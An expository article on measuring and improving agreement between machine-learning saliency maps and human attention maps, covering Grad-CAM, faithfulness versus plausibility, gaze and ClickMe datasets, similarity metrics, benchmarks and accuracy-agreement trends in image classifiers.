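# Model-agnostic methods for aligning machine learning explanations with human attention

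## What does it mean for an explanation to match human attention?

Explanations of machine learning models often take the form of a saliency map, which scores each part of the input, such as a pixel, image patch or word, by how much it mattered to the model's output. Software displays the scores as a heatmap over an image or as shading on the words of a text. The procedure that produces the map is called an explanation method. A human attention map is a comparable map made from people doing a task themselves. An eye tracker can record where they look, or they can click on or mark the part of the input that gives the answer.

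Agreement is the measured similarity between a saliency map and a human attention map. Some researchers only measure it, for example to see whether a model that detects disease in X-rays relies on the regions where radiologists look. Others try to increase it by training the model on human maps or by altering the explanation. How much a high score matters depends on what each map records. The word "attention" obscures this because it refers to looking and noticing in people, but to a particular calculation in a neural network.

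### The models

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and computes a score for each class on a fixed list, such as bird species. It predicts the class with the highest score. Developers train a classifier on examples labeled with the correct answer. During training, a program computes gradients, the rates at which the error would change if each of the model's internal numbers, called parameters, changed slightly. The program then uses them to adjust each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. A model is differentiable if these gradients exist through the whole model, as they do in most neural networks.

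A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, and the grid of its responses is a feature map. Early filters tend to respond to edges and colours, and later ones to larger things such as eyes or wheels. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and relates the patches to one another by attention. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text, so every word of its answer is an output that might need explaining.

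### Attention weights

Attention in computing began as an imitation of human attention. In *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, Brauwers and Frasincar (2022) trace it to computer vision researchers who hoped to save computation by having a model process only some regions of an image. Its present form came from machine translation, and in *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built an entire network on it, the Transformer.

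For each position, meaning a word or an image patch, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Brauwers and Frasincar suggest reading the query as a question, a request for the information needed at that point. The keys are what the network compares the question with, and the values are the content each position can supply. To update one position, the network multiplies its query with every key, entry by entry, and adds up the products, which gives one number per key. It divides these numbers by the square root of the key's length, because very large numbers leave the gradients too small for training. A function called softmax then turns them into shares: it raises the constant e to the power of each number and divides by the total. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These shares are the attention weights. The network multiplies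 each value by its weight and adds up the results. With Q, K and V for all the queries, keys and values, and d for the length of a key, the whole calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

In the original Transformer, every attention layer had eight "heads" that calculated attention weights in parallel. The half of the model that processes the input had six layers, so one input produced 48 tables of weights, each with a row and a column for every word. Getting a single map requires choosing one of these tables or merging them.

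Vaswani and colleagues thought that attention might make models more interpretable as a side benefit. Brauwers and Frasincar go further, calling each weight "a direct indication" of how important a feature is, a reading that researchers have disputed since 2019. The formula supports a narrower claim, that a weight sets how much of one position's value enters one sum at one step. That value may already combine information from several positions. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, point out that when a network has already run through the whole sentence, the weight on a word applies to a representation of the word in context, which includes information from the other words.

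### Saliency maps

Other explanation methods work backwards from the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. Near any given image, a weighted sum also approximates a deep network's score, and its weights are the gradients of the class score with respect to the pixels. One backward pass through the network computes them all. For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute gradient among a pixel's colour channels as its saliency. The map therefore marks the pixels where a small change would move the score most, which need not be the pixels whose removal would move it most.

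Pixel gradients give fine detail, but the maps for different classes can look much alike. Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, gives up the detail to get maps that differ by class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the feature maps of a CNN's last convolutional layer, where the filters respond to parts of objects and still keep their place in the image. The method has four steps:

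1. Choose a class and compute the gradient of its score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the gradients over each feature map. The average is that feature map's importance for the class.
3. Multiply each feature map by its importance and add the results together.
4. Set negative totals to zero, which leaves only the places that count in favour of the class.

Grad-CAM computes the map max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ), where Aᵏ is the k-th feature map and αₖ is its importance. For the CNNs that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, this map is a 14 by 14 grid, which is enlarged to cover the image. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covers the cat and the map for "dog" covers the dog. An older method, class activation mapping, required a CNN with a particular final stage, so developers had to rebuild and retrain other networks to use it. Grad-CAM works on any CNN without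 such changes, provided the user can access the feature maps and gradients.

The same model and the same photograph can thus yield quite different maps. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, write agreement in a way that makes the consequence plain. Let f be the trained classifier, Φ the explanation method, x an image, ŷ the class that f predicts for it, G the human map for that image and S a measure of similarity. Then

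agreement(f, Φ) = average over images of S( Φ(f, x, ŷ), G )

How well an explanation agrees with human attention depends on both the model f and the explanation method Φ. A researcher can increase agreement by changing f or by changing only Φ.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

A saliency map that looks right to people may not be true of the model, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers should stop conflating two existing terms, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A saliency map is faithful to the extent that the output in fact depended on the parts with high scores. They give the example of a judge who receives a forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together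 with an explanation, and who takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, because anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text model whose heatmap marks random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though none of the maps reflected how the model worked.

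Agreement with human attention maps is a measure of plausibility. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) note that researchers often quantify plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble those of human annotators. They also give an invented example in which training for this resemblance does harm. A system judges film reviews using a selector, which picks out some words, and a predictor, which computes a verdict from those words alone. Developers have trained the selector to imitate people's choices of words. In the data, the word "Iran" is associated with negative reviews, but people avoid giving it as a reason. Training can then produce a selector that responds to "Iran" by passing the word "disappointed" to the predictor. The highlight looks reasonable, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change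 the verdict from negative to positive.

Testing faithfulness requires changing the input and observing the output, as replacing a word does. The common version is erasure, which deletes the parts of the input with the highest scores and measures how much the output changes. *CAMAL* (2026), a method that trains a model's attention towards the outlines of objects, includes such a test. The test removes pixels in order of importance and records how fast the model's confidence falls, then puts pixels back and records how fast it recovers. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) explains that such tests are needed because attention patterns that fit human intuition may merely correlate with a model's behaviour, and nobody can tell whether they cause it without an intervention.

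Even careful work can conflate the two terms. Tutek and Šnajder first describe a faithful measure as one that represents the true reasoning behind a model's decision. To make this precise, they then suppose an oracle that sorts the words of a text into relevant and irrelevant as a human reader would. They call attention weights faithful if they fall mostly on the relevant words. Under that definition, a map that correctly showed the role of "Iran" would count as unfaithful.

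Researchers disagree about how faithful an explanation must be. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of an opaque model "must be wrong", because a perfectly faithful one would equal the model and make the original model unnecessary. If an explanation is right nine times in ten, users can't trust it in any given case, so for serious decisions Rudin wants models simple enough to need no separate explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that an explanation approximates the model and loses information. They conclude that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness, by task or by type of input, until they can say when a method is faithful enough to use. Their approach is more practical for image models, because simple models of comparable accuracy are harder to find for images than for tabular data.

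A faithful map may be useful because it matches human attention poorly. If it shows that a bird classifier depends on the water behind the bird, the developer has found a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is not part of the task.

### Where, how and why

If a heatmap is faithful to the model and also matches the human attention map, the model and the person use evidence from the same location. They may still differ in how they combine that evidence and why they count it as a reason, but the heatmap cannot show these differences because it shows only where the evidence is.

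*CRAFT* (2022), a method that explains predictions by concepts, describes the shortcoming of heatmaps as showing "where" but not "what". Rudin gives the example of a dog picture for which the heatmap of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute". Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, found something similar in a classifier of bird species, whose heatmaps almost always marked the head or upper body, whatever the species. For a woodpecker called the Northern Flicker, the heatmap marked the black eye and a red stripe on the head, but could not show whether colour or shape had been decisive. Their method splits the heatmap by the internal features that contribute to it and displays sample images for each feature. For this prediction, it ranked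 a dotted texture first and located the dots on the bird's torso. They also show three faces for which a model's age estimates all drew on the eye region, but large irises went with the youngest group, visible white of the eye with the middle one, and wrinkles with the oldest.

How features combine matters as much as which features are involved. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) explains why a neural network classifies the sentence "This is not bad" as positive. The explanation gives positive scores to both "not" and "bad", although only the two words together make the sentence positive. A person would mark the same two words, but the marks alone don't show whether the model handles negation or has learned to treat "bad" as praise.

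The question of why something counts as a reason comes from the study of how people explain behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish causal attribution, which identifies what brought a decision about, from social attribution, the intent that people read into it unprompted. When a translation system always renders "doctor" in the masculine, users may assume it believes doctors are men, though it has no explicit beliefs. Similarly, readers may take highlighted words for a summary made before the decision or for evidence chosen afterwards to support it, and the highlighting looks the same in either case. The highlighting may also carry information that no reader would think of. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess a model's decisions from only the positions of its highlights. For one system that sorted news stories into four topics, the guesses were right about 35% of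 the time, against 25% by chance. This does not prove that the system used the positions as a code, but nothing in its design prevented it.

Knowing which part of the input a model used is still useful. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that a developer faced with an error wants to know whether the model used the wrong part or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part, because the remedies differ. A faithful map helps to distinguish these cases, but it adds little once the model is using the right part.

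### Three senses of "model-agnostic"

The claim that a method works "whatever the model" also needs taking apart, because researchers use "model-agnostic" for different things.

In its oldest use, "model-agnostic" describes an explanation method that needs only a model's inputs and outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues argue for treating the model as a black box, so that a company can replace one model with another, or compare two models, and keep the same style of explanation. LIME, SHAP and RISE are well-known methods of this type. *RISE* (2018), for example, needs no access to parameters, features or gradients. Grad-CAM is not model-agnostic, because it uses a CNN's feature maps. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) defines the category and warns that such explanations may not reflect how the model decides.

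A training procedure is model-agnostic if it can run on any differentiable network. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) introduced a way to find starting parameters from which a network can learn a new task in a few gradient steps. The procedure makes no assumption about architecture, but it needs full access to the model's parameters and gradients, which a black-box method does not. An explanation loss, a training penalty on the difference between a saliency map and a human map, can be model-agnostic in this sense if the explanation method is differentiable and applies to the network. A procedure that runs on any network may still work better on some than on others. *Meta-Learning and Universality* (2017) describes the meta-learning procedure as compatible with any neural network architecture, but adds that some architectures improve its performance.

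Finally, a result can be model-agnostic in the sense that it holds across different architectures. That is an empirical claim, and only as broad as the set of models tested. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) offer an add-on for attention that they say is easy to port to any neural architecture. Portability is a property of the design, so the evidence on generality comes from their tests on five kinds of text network. In one set of comparisons across these networks, the add-on improved faithfulness in 30 of 45 cases.

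Comparisons between architectures are also hard to interpret, because agreement with human attention depends on both the model and the explanation method. Stefani and colleagues compared CNNs, ViTs and a newer type of network called Vision Mamba with records of human gaze, which they kept out of training so that any agreement would arise on its own. They used Grad-CAM and two related methods for the CNNs, and a separate method for each of the other two families. A gap between two families in such a study could therefore come from the models or from the explanation methods.

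### A worked example

A small invented classifier shows how these distinctions bear on attempts to raise agreement. It gives each photograph a score for "duck":

score = 3 × background + 1 × bird

"Background" is 1 if the picture contains water and 0 if not, and "bird" is 1 if it contains a duck and 0 if not. The training photographs mostly showed ducks on water, so the model learned to use water as a shortcut. For a duck on a pond, the score is 4, of which the water contributes 3 and the duck 1, so a faithful map assigns 75% to the background and 25% to the bird. A person asked to mark the evidence assigns 5% to the background and 95% to the bird. One simple measure of agreement adds up the smaller of the two shares for each region. Here that is 5% plus 25%, or 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

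An engineer can improve on 0.30 in two ways. The first is to redraw the map with a rule that shifts colour onto the bird until the bird has 90% of it. The second is to retrain the classifier until its parameters are 1 for the background and 9 for the bird, so that a faithful map gives the bird 90% without redrawing. The classifier reports a duck whenever the score exceeds half of its maximum.

| | Bird's share of the map | Agreement | Score for an empty pond | Score for a duck on a lawn |
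|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 25% | 0.30 | 3 of 4: "duck" | 1 of 4: "no duck" |
| Map redrawn | 90% | 0.95 | 3 of 4: "duck" | 1 of 4: "no duck" |
| Classifier retrained | 90% | 0.95 | 1 of 10: "no duck" | 9 of 10: "duck" |

For the duck on the pond, the redrawn map and the retrained classifier's map are identical, so any measure of agreement with human attention gives them the same score. Only retraining changes the classifier, and detecting that change requires a different photograph. Even then, the match is only in location. The 9 might come from the duck's green head, while a birdwatcher would identify the duck by its bill.

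Gradients, contributions and erasure all give the same shares here because the score is a sum. If the score were background multiplied by bird, deleting either one would bring it to zero, and no single division into percentages would be correct. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, every claim that a heatmap is faithful assumes that parts of an input contribute independently, an assumption they decline to endorse.

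*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) shows that, for several standard explanation methods, two models with the same explanations make the same predictions up to a constant. In the duck example, this follows because the gradients are the parameters themselves. The result doesn't guarantee that retraining changes what a model relies on, because the paper's training method doesn't require identical explanations. The method compares gradient maps with maps of human clicks at reduced resolution, keeps only the positive part, and applies the penalty only to images with click data. A model can therefore satisfy the penalty and still depend on the pond.

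Experiments like those in the last two columns of the table can test whether it does. *Saliency-R1* (2026) reports one on a VLM trained with a reward for saliency maps that fall on the right region. The experiment added random noise to the foreground of test images, and separately to the background, and compared the loss of accuracy with that of the model before this training. The trained model lost more accuracy than the earlier model when the noise was on the foreground and less when it was on the background, as the retrained duck classifier would.

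## How are human attention and its agreement with a model measured?

To calculate agreement, a researcher needs a human attention map and a measure of its similarity to the model's saliency map. There are several kinds of each, and depending on the choice, the same saliency map can appear to match human attention closely or not at all.

### Eye tracking

An eye tracker records fixations, the short pauses in which the eye rests on one spot. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, describe a standard collection of 300 photographs. Thirty-nine people looked at each one for two seconds, long enough for four to six fixations. They were given no task, a condition called free viewing. The researchers turn the fixations into a map by blurring each point by one degree of visual angle, about 35 pixels in their set-up. The blur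 allows for the tracker's error and for the size of the area the eye sees sharply.

People look at an image differently when they have to explain its label. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *HSI*, had 20 people view the same 160 images twice. In the first session, they looked freely at each image for five seconds. In the second, they also saw a label, such as "zebra", and typed reasons why the object could have that label. Their gaze in the second session concentrated on a few key features and went less often to things unrelated to the object. A classifier's saliency map also explains a label, so it is fairer to compare the map with gaze from the second session.

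Many gaze collections were not made for this purpose, and the tasks given to viewers differ between them. Stefani and colleagues used three collections. In the first, 25 people with no knowledge of birds compared pictures of two similar species, then had three seconds to decide which species a new picture showed. In the second, 20 people looked freely at 120 portraits. In the third, one radiologist read 1,083 chest X-rays. Stefani and colleagues warn that gaze maps are comparable within a collection but not between collections.

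### Why gaze is not a reason

Even when viewers have a task, gaze data show where they looked, which may not be where the evidence was. Fixations cluster in the middle of pictures regardless of content, partly because photographers put their subject there and partly because of viewers' habits.

People also see things that they do not fixate. Sharp vision covers about one degree. In a test by Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning what and where to attend*, participants sorted pictures five to eleven degrees wide into animals and non-animals after seeing them for 0.4 seconds. The eye makes about three fixations a second, according to *TurkerGaze* (2015), a webcam eye-tracking system. The participants therefore had time for one or two fixations, and saw the rest of the picture without looking straight at it.

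Finally, people look at things in order to rule them out. Some of the 1,083 X-rays were normal. On those, the radiologist looked for signs of disease and found none, so the gaze map marks the places checked. No single region showed that the chest was healthy. If a classifier closely matched this map, it would be highlighting the places the radiologist searched, but the match would not show that it classified the X-ray as normal for the same reasons as the radiologist.

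### Mouse movements in place of gaze

Eye trackers are expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes that work over the internet. The largest is *SALICON* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2015), a collection of 20,000 images that began as a record of how people freely explore pictures. Participants see an image that is sharp only around the cursor, and the blur updates as they move the cursor. *BubbleView* (2017) is a related tool that records separate clicks instead of continuous movement.

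Jiang and colleagues judged their mouse data a good reference for evaluating programs that predict gaze. But *Saliency Revisited* (Tavakoli, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) compared mouse data with eye tracking and found that the mouse data were more scattered, that different people's maps agreed less with one another, and that the maps did not fully match gaze. Tavakoli and colleagues considered mouse data acceptable for training such programs but less reliable for choosing between them. One likely cause of these differences is that hands move more slowly than eyes. *TurkerGaze* notes that SALICON's method of processing mouse movements can leave up to 100 "fixations" a second. Measuring a model's agreement with people is a form of evaluation, the use for which mouse data are weakest. SALICON's participants also viewed the images freely, with no label to explain.

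### Clicktionary and ClickMe

In two games, people indicate directly which parts of an image matter. Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017) introduced one of them, Clicktionary, in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* One player picks out parts of a photograph, and a second player sees only those parts on a blank canvas and tries to recognise the object. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) reports that pairing up players was slow and that the game produced maps for just 200 images.

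ClickMe replaces the second player with a CNN. The photographs come from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures in 1,000 categories. The player sees a photograph with its category written above it. After a first click, the cursor paints every spot it passes over, and the network receives those spots enlarged to roughly twice their size. The round ends when the right category is among the network's top five predictions, or after seven seconds. Players earned more points for faster recognition, and the top scorers won gift cards. In 2017, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images, an average of between two and three maps per image, so a single player's habits can strongly affect the result. Fel and colleagues consider the Clicktionary maps more reliable, though there are far fewer of them.

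Linsley and colleagues found no sign that players had learned to mark what helped the network instead of what they themselves found useful. The 200 most active players helped the network reach the right answer in 53.6% of rounds in both the first and second halves of their games. On ten images that appeared in both games, the ClickMe and Clicktionary maps correlated at 0.59, about as strongly as repeated runs of Clicktionary did with one another.

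In the timed test with animals, Linsley and colleagues hid most of each picture and uncovered the pixels in order of importance, using ClickMe maps for one group of 60 people and SALICON maps for another. The ClickMe group reached its best accuracy with 6% of the pixels visible, while the SALICON group needed the whole picture. So the ClickMe maps mark parts that are enough for recognition, whereas people viewing freely often look elsewhere. The ClickMe players mostly chose the faces of animals, even snakes, and the fronts of vehicles.

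Even so, a click map records what a player thinks would help someone else. It can leave out evidence that people use unconsciously, and it includes whatever the cursor crossed on its way to the next feature.

### Outlines and marked words

Annotators can also mark their reasons without a game. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) asked people to outline the areas that explain the object in each of 1,100 photographs. Ten people marked each image, and each pixel's value in the resulting map reflects how many of them included it. For text, annotators selected the words and phrases that explained why a film review was positive or negative, or why a message belonged to a medical or an electronics newsgroup. Each word's score reflects how often they chose it.

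These rationales come closer to people's reasons than gaze does, but processing can remove part of what annotators marked. Mohseni and colleagues trimmed every drawn area to the exact outline of the object, to remove the effects of unsteady hands. This also removes any background that an annotator marked on purpose. If people recognise a boat partly by the water, their map will not show it, and a model that also uses the water will get a lower agreement score.

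### Five measures of similarity

Before comparing two maps, researchers usually resize them to match and scale each so its values sum to 1. Below, P is the model's share at a pixel, Q is the human share at the same pixel, and n is the number of pixels, so the average share in both maps is 1/n. Each Σ is a sum over all pixels.

Pearson correlation measures whether the two maps rise and fall together:

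Pearson = Σ (P − 1/n)(Q − 1/n) / √[ Σ (P − 1/n)² × Σ (Q − 1/n)² ]

The Pearson correlation between a human attention map and a model's explanation map runs from −1 to 1. Making one map brighter or raising its contrast evenly doesn't change the score. A few very bright pixels can dominate it, and a low score doesn't show whether the model's map missed areas people attended to or marked areas they didn't.

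Spearman rank correlation ranks the values in each image from darkest to brightest and then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Any change that preserves the order has no effect. For example, a four-cell image with shares of 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 has a perfect rank correlation with one of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, although the first puts nearly everything in one cell and the second is almost even. The order of the dark background pixels also counts as much as the order of the bright ones.

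Normalised scanpath saliency works on the fixations themselves instead of a blurred map. With σ for the standard deviation of the model's map, it is

NSS = average of (P − 1/n) / σ over the fixated pixels

A score of 0 means chance, a score of 1 means that people looked at places one standard deviation above the map's average, and there is no fixed maximum. Bylinskii and colleagues show that the score is closely related to Pearson correlation, and both treat missed and superfluous regions in much the same way.

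Two other measures ask how much of the total lies in the same place. Jensen-Shannon similarity compares each map with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSS = 1 − ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) − ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

It is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that do not overlap. Chi-square similarity is

CSS = 1 − Σ (P − Q)² / (P + Q)

and runs from −1 to 1. Because of the division, a given difference costs more where both maps are faint. Unlike the correlations, both measures respond to contrast, and both give high scores to any two maps that are spread thinly over the whole image.

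All five compare each pixel only with the pixel at the same position in the other map. A bright spot just beside the human one scores no better than a spot in the opposite corner unless blurring makes the two overlap, so the amount of blur affects the score. Of the eight measures that Bylinskii and colleagues examined, only earth mover's distance takes distance into account. It measures how far one map's content would have to move to form the other.

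### An example with four cells

Three pairs of maps show how much the measures can differ. For normalised scanpath saliency, we assume that people's fixations are distributed in proportion to the values in the human map.

| Human map | Model map | Rank | Pearson | NSS | JSS | CSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.24, 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
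| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.04 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

In the top row, the person's and the model's maps peak in different cells, but both are nearly flat, so they overlap almost entirely. A completely flat model map, which contains no information about the image, would have a chi-square similarity of 0.998. In the middle row, the maps peak in the same cell and differ only in that the model's has less contrast, yet their chi-square similarity is lower than that of the top pair.

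How the maps are prepared can reverse the ranking. Stefani and colleagues stretch each map so that its values run from 0 to 1, then scale it to a total of 1. This turns the maps in the top row into (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and their chi-square similarity drops from 0.99 to −1. The maps in the middle row become identical and score 1. Pearson correlation does not change in either case. In a real image, a single dark pixel can set the lowest value, so broad maps stay broad after stretching.

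Stefani and colleagues found such a split in one model's maps of chest X-rays, where chi-square similarity averaged 0.87 and Pearson correlation averaged −0.01. They conclude that the model found the right region but not the right intensities within it. The bottom row of the table gives a reason to doubt this. The two maps in that row share the same half of the image and disagree about which cell in it matters more, yet their correlation is 0.85 because both are empty everywhere else. If the X-ray maps had shared a limited region in this way, their correlation should also have been well above zero. It is more likely that both maps covered most of the image, or that a few very bright pixels dominated the correlation.

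These disagreements also affect which map counts as best. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) took several programs that predict gaze and, for each program, derived the map that would score best on each of seven measures. Maps for the same measure from different programs looked more alike than maps for different measures from the same program.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark fixes the images, the human maps and the measure, so that researchers can compare explanations without recruiting people each time. Mohseni and colleagues built theirs on the drawn areas and used mean absolute error, the average difference in brightness per pixel. They then had 200 people rate Grad-CAM heatmaps of cats and dogs as explanations, from 1 to 10. The ratings correlated only moderately with the benchmark's scores (0.43), and less with scores based on the animal's plain outline (0.27). Raters were more forgiving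 of heatmaps that spilled into the background than of those that missed part of the animal. The benchmark is based on the assumption that the explanations are faithful, which it does not test.

Yang and colleagues based their human saliency benchmark on gaze. They extended the task with labels to 62 people and had two data scientists grade the typed explanations. People whose gaze ranged more widely wrote better explanations (correlation 0.48), so the benchmark uses only the wide-ranging group's fixations. It is therefore a reasonable standard for explanations, since it represents people who explain well, but it does not show where people in general look.

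To avoid further recordings, Yang and colleagues trained a network, the human saliency imitator, to predict these gaze maps from an image and a label. On images held out of training, its maps had a Pearson correlation of 0.88 with the real ones. They then used its predictions in place of real gaze maps to rank three explanation methods on ImageNet pictures. RISE had the lowest mean absolute error at 0.44, followed by Grad-CAM at 0.70 and guided backpropagation, a gradient method that mostly marks edges, at 0.89. The ranking is less reliable than the 0.88 suggests, because the gaze recordings covered 20 kinds of object and ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so nobody has checked the imitator against real gaze for most of them. Mean absolute error also depends on a map's overall brightness, so how much of the picture a method highlights can raise or lower its score.

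Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Explanation Alignment*, average agreement over a whole dataset and report it alongside accuracy as a property of the model. The human region comes from existing annotations, such as boxes around objects. One of their scores converts the saliency map to a region, then divides the area the two regions share by the area they cover together. The other, called the pointing game, counts how often the map's brightest point falls inside the human region.

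One experiment added a coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits. One model was trained on images where the square's colour gave away the digit, and another on images where the colour was random. Both were at least 98% accurate on test images with the giveaway colour. However, the brightest point of the explanation lay on the digit in 5% of cases for the first model, compared with 70% for the second. This difference exposed the first model's shortcut without anyone having to suspect the square.

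A low score can reflect an incomplete annotation rather than a faulty model. In a smile detector trained on balanced data, the brightest point fell in the mouth region in only 26% of images, but the annotation had left out the cheeks and eyes, which also show a smile. Scores also depend heavily on the explanation method. Across 195 ImageNet models, overlap scores ranged from 0 to 0.2 with pixel gradients, while Grad-CAM gave 0.1 to 0.6 on the 150 models it suited. Bang and colleagues advise using one method throughout a comparison. Even then, they caution against comparing CNNs with transformers, because pixel gradients produce maps with a different texture for each.

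### The human ceiling and the average map

People do not agree perfectly with one another, so a model's correlation with human maps is judged against a human ceiling, which is the level of agreement between people. Linsley and colleagues compared the ClickMe maps of two randomly chosen players for the same image and found an average rank correlation of 0.58. Fel and colleagues split the players into random halves, compared the halves' maps and repeated this 1,000 times, which gave 0.66. Both teams divide a model's score by their ceiling, so a raw score of 0.29 is 50% of the human level by the first calculation and 44% by the second.

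The ceiling rises with the number of people because averaging removes individual quirks. In the collection of 300 photographs, one person's fixation map predicted the others' fixations with a normalised scanpath saliency of 1.65. Bylinskii and colleagues extrapolated from groups of 1 to 19 people and estimated that an unlimited number would reach 3.29. A model can therefore predict fixations better than one person's map does and still do worse than a larger group's map. No ceiling can be estimated for the X-rays because only one radiologist read them.

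Scores also need a floor, which should usually be above zero. Linsley and colleagues compared ClickMe maps from different players for different images and still found an average correlation of 0.18, which is 31% of their ceiling. Much of this correlation probably comes from the shared preference for the centre. A stricter control is to average the human maps over many images and use the resulting central blob as the prediction for every image. Fel and colleagues did this with ClickMe and found that only 42 of the 84 networks they tested agreed with people better than the average map did.

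How well such a control does depends on the measure. On the 300 photographs, a plain centre map had a Pearson correlation of 0.38 with human gaze, below the 0.53 of a single real observer. On histogram intersection, the measure used for the duck classifier, the centre map scored higher than the observer, 0.45 against 0.38. This measure gives low scores to maps with gaps, and one person's few fixations leave most of the picture empty. Bylinskii and colleagues point out that looking at the centre is part of natural viewing, so a program that predicts gaze may rightly include it. A saliency map meant to explain a decision about a particular image has to do better than a centre map.

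At a minimum, a study should report Pearson or rank correlation together with Jensen-Shannon or chi-square similarity, because measures from only one of these pairs can miss the failures in the four-cell example. A second measure from the same pair, or normalised scanpath saliency alongside Pearson, adds much less. The study should also score the human ceiling and the average map on the same measures, after the same blurring and scaling as the model's maps.

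## Do models use the same regions as people without being trained to?

Models trained without human attention maps still agree with people to some extent, though usually much less than people agree with each other. *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai, Khan and colleagues, 2019) found a gap between network attention and task-driven human gaze in all three tasks it studied: outlining the main object in a picture, recognising actions in video, and telling similar categories apart.

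Agreement between models and people can come from the model's architecture, what the model learned, or the explanation method. Some of it also comes from people's tendency to focus on the middle of the picture. Few studies separate these causes cleanly, but several hold at least one of them constant.

### Accuracy and agreement in image classifiers

Fel and colleagues computed pixel-gradient maps for 84 networks, including CNNs and ViTs, and compared them with people's ClickMe maps. The network that matched people's maps best, a CNN called DenseNet121, reached 38% of the human ceiling, which is a rank correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate at 85.8% on ImageNet, reached only 22%, the same as BagNet33, which had an accuracy of 63%. The trade-off also appeared with the Clicktionary maps. The networks'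 maps covered more of the surroundings than people's did.

The trend is more informative than the 38% figure because pixel gradients tend to produce low scores. Bang and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps often overlapped human regions far more than gradient maps did.

Members of the same group later found a trend with a different shape. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) tested hundreds of networks from a public library that covers a decade of computer vision. About 30% of them were as accurate as people on a version of ImageNet that allows for several objects in one picture. Agreement with ClickMe maps rose with accuracy up to a point, then fell steeply as accuracy increased further.

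The network at the peak was a CNN that had undergone adversarial training, in which developers alter images slightly to fool the network and train it to answer correctly anyway. It captured about half of the variance in the human maps. Adversarial training makes the network's output less sensitive to small pixel changes, and a pixel gradient measures that sensitivity. Part of the network's lead may therefore come from cleaner gradient maps rather than from using evidence more like humans do.

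Linsley and colleagues also looked for design choices that predicted agreement with people. Among networks below the peak in accuracy, the training data and training routine helped explain which ones agreed more, but these links disappeared among the more accurate networks.

Brain recordings show a similar rise and fall without relying on saliency maps. Researchers can use a network's internal responses to a picture to predict how neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, respond to the same picture. These predictions improved as ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, then got worse at higher accuracies. At their best, the networks explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. EVA-02, a network from 2023 whose family of models outperformed people on ImageNet, predicted these responses about as well as a small network from 2019.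 These results make it less likely that the fall in agreement is only a by-product of gradient maps, although they test how a network represents an image and not which regions determine its answer.

Linsley and colleagues attribute the fall to features that people rarely use, such as background textures and watermarks. Fel and colleagues add that many ImageNet labels are wrong, so some of the recent gains in accuracy may come from shortcuts in the dataset. Both accounts could be true, but to confirm either, researchers would have to remove the suspected features and see whether the models' answers change.

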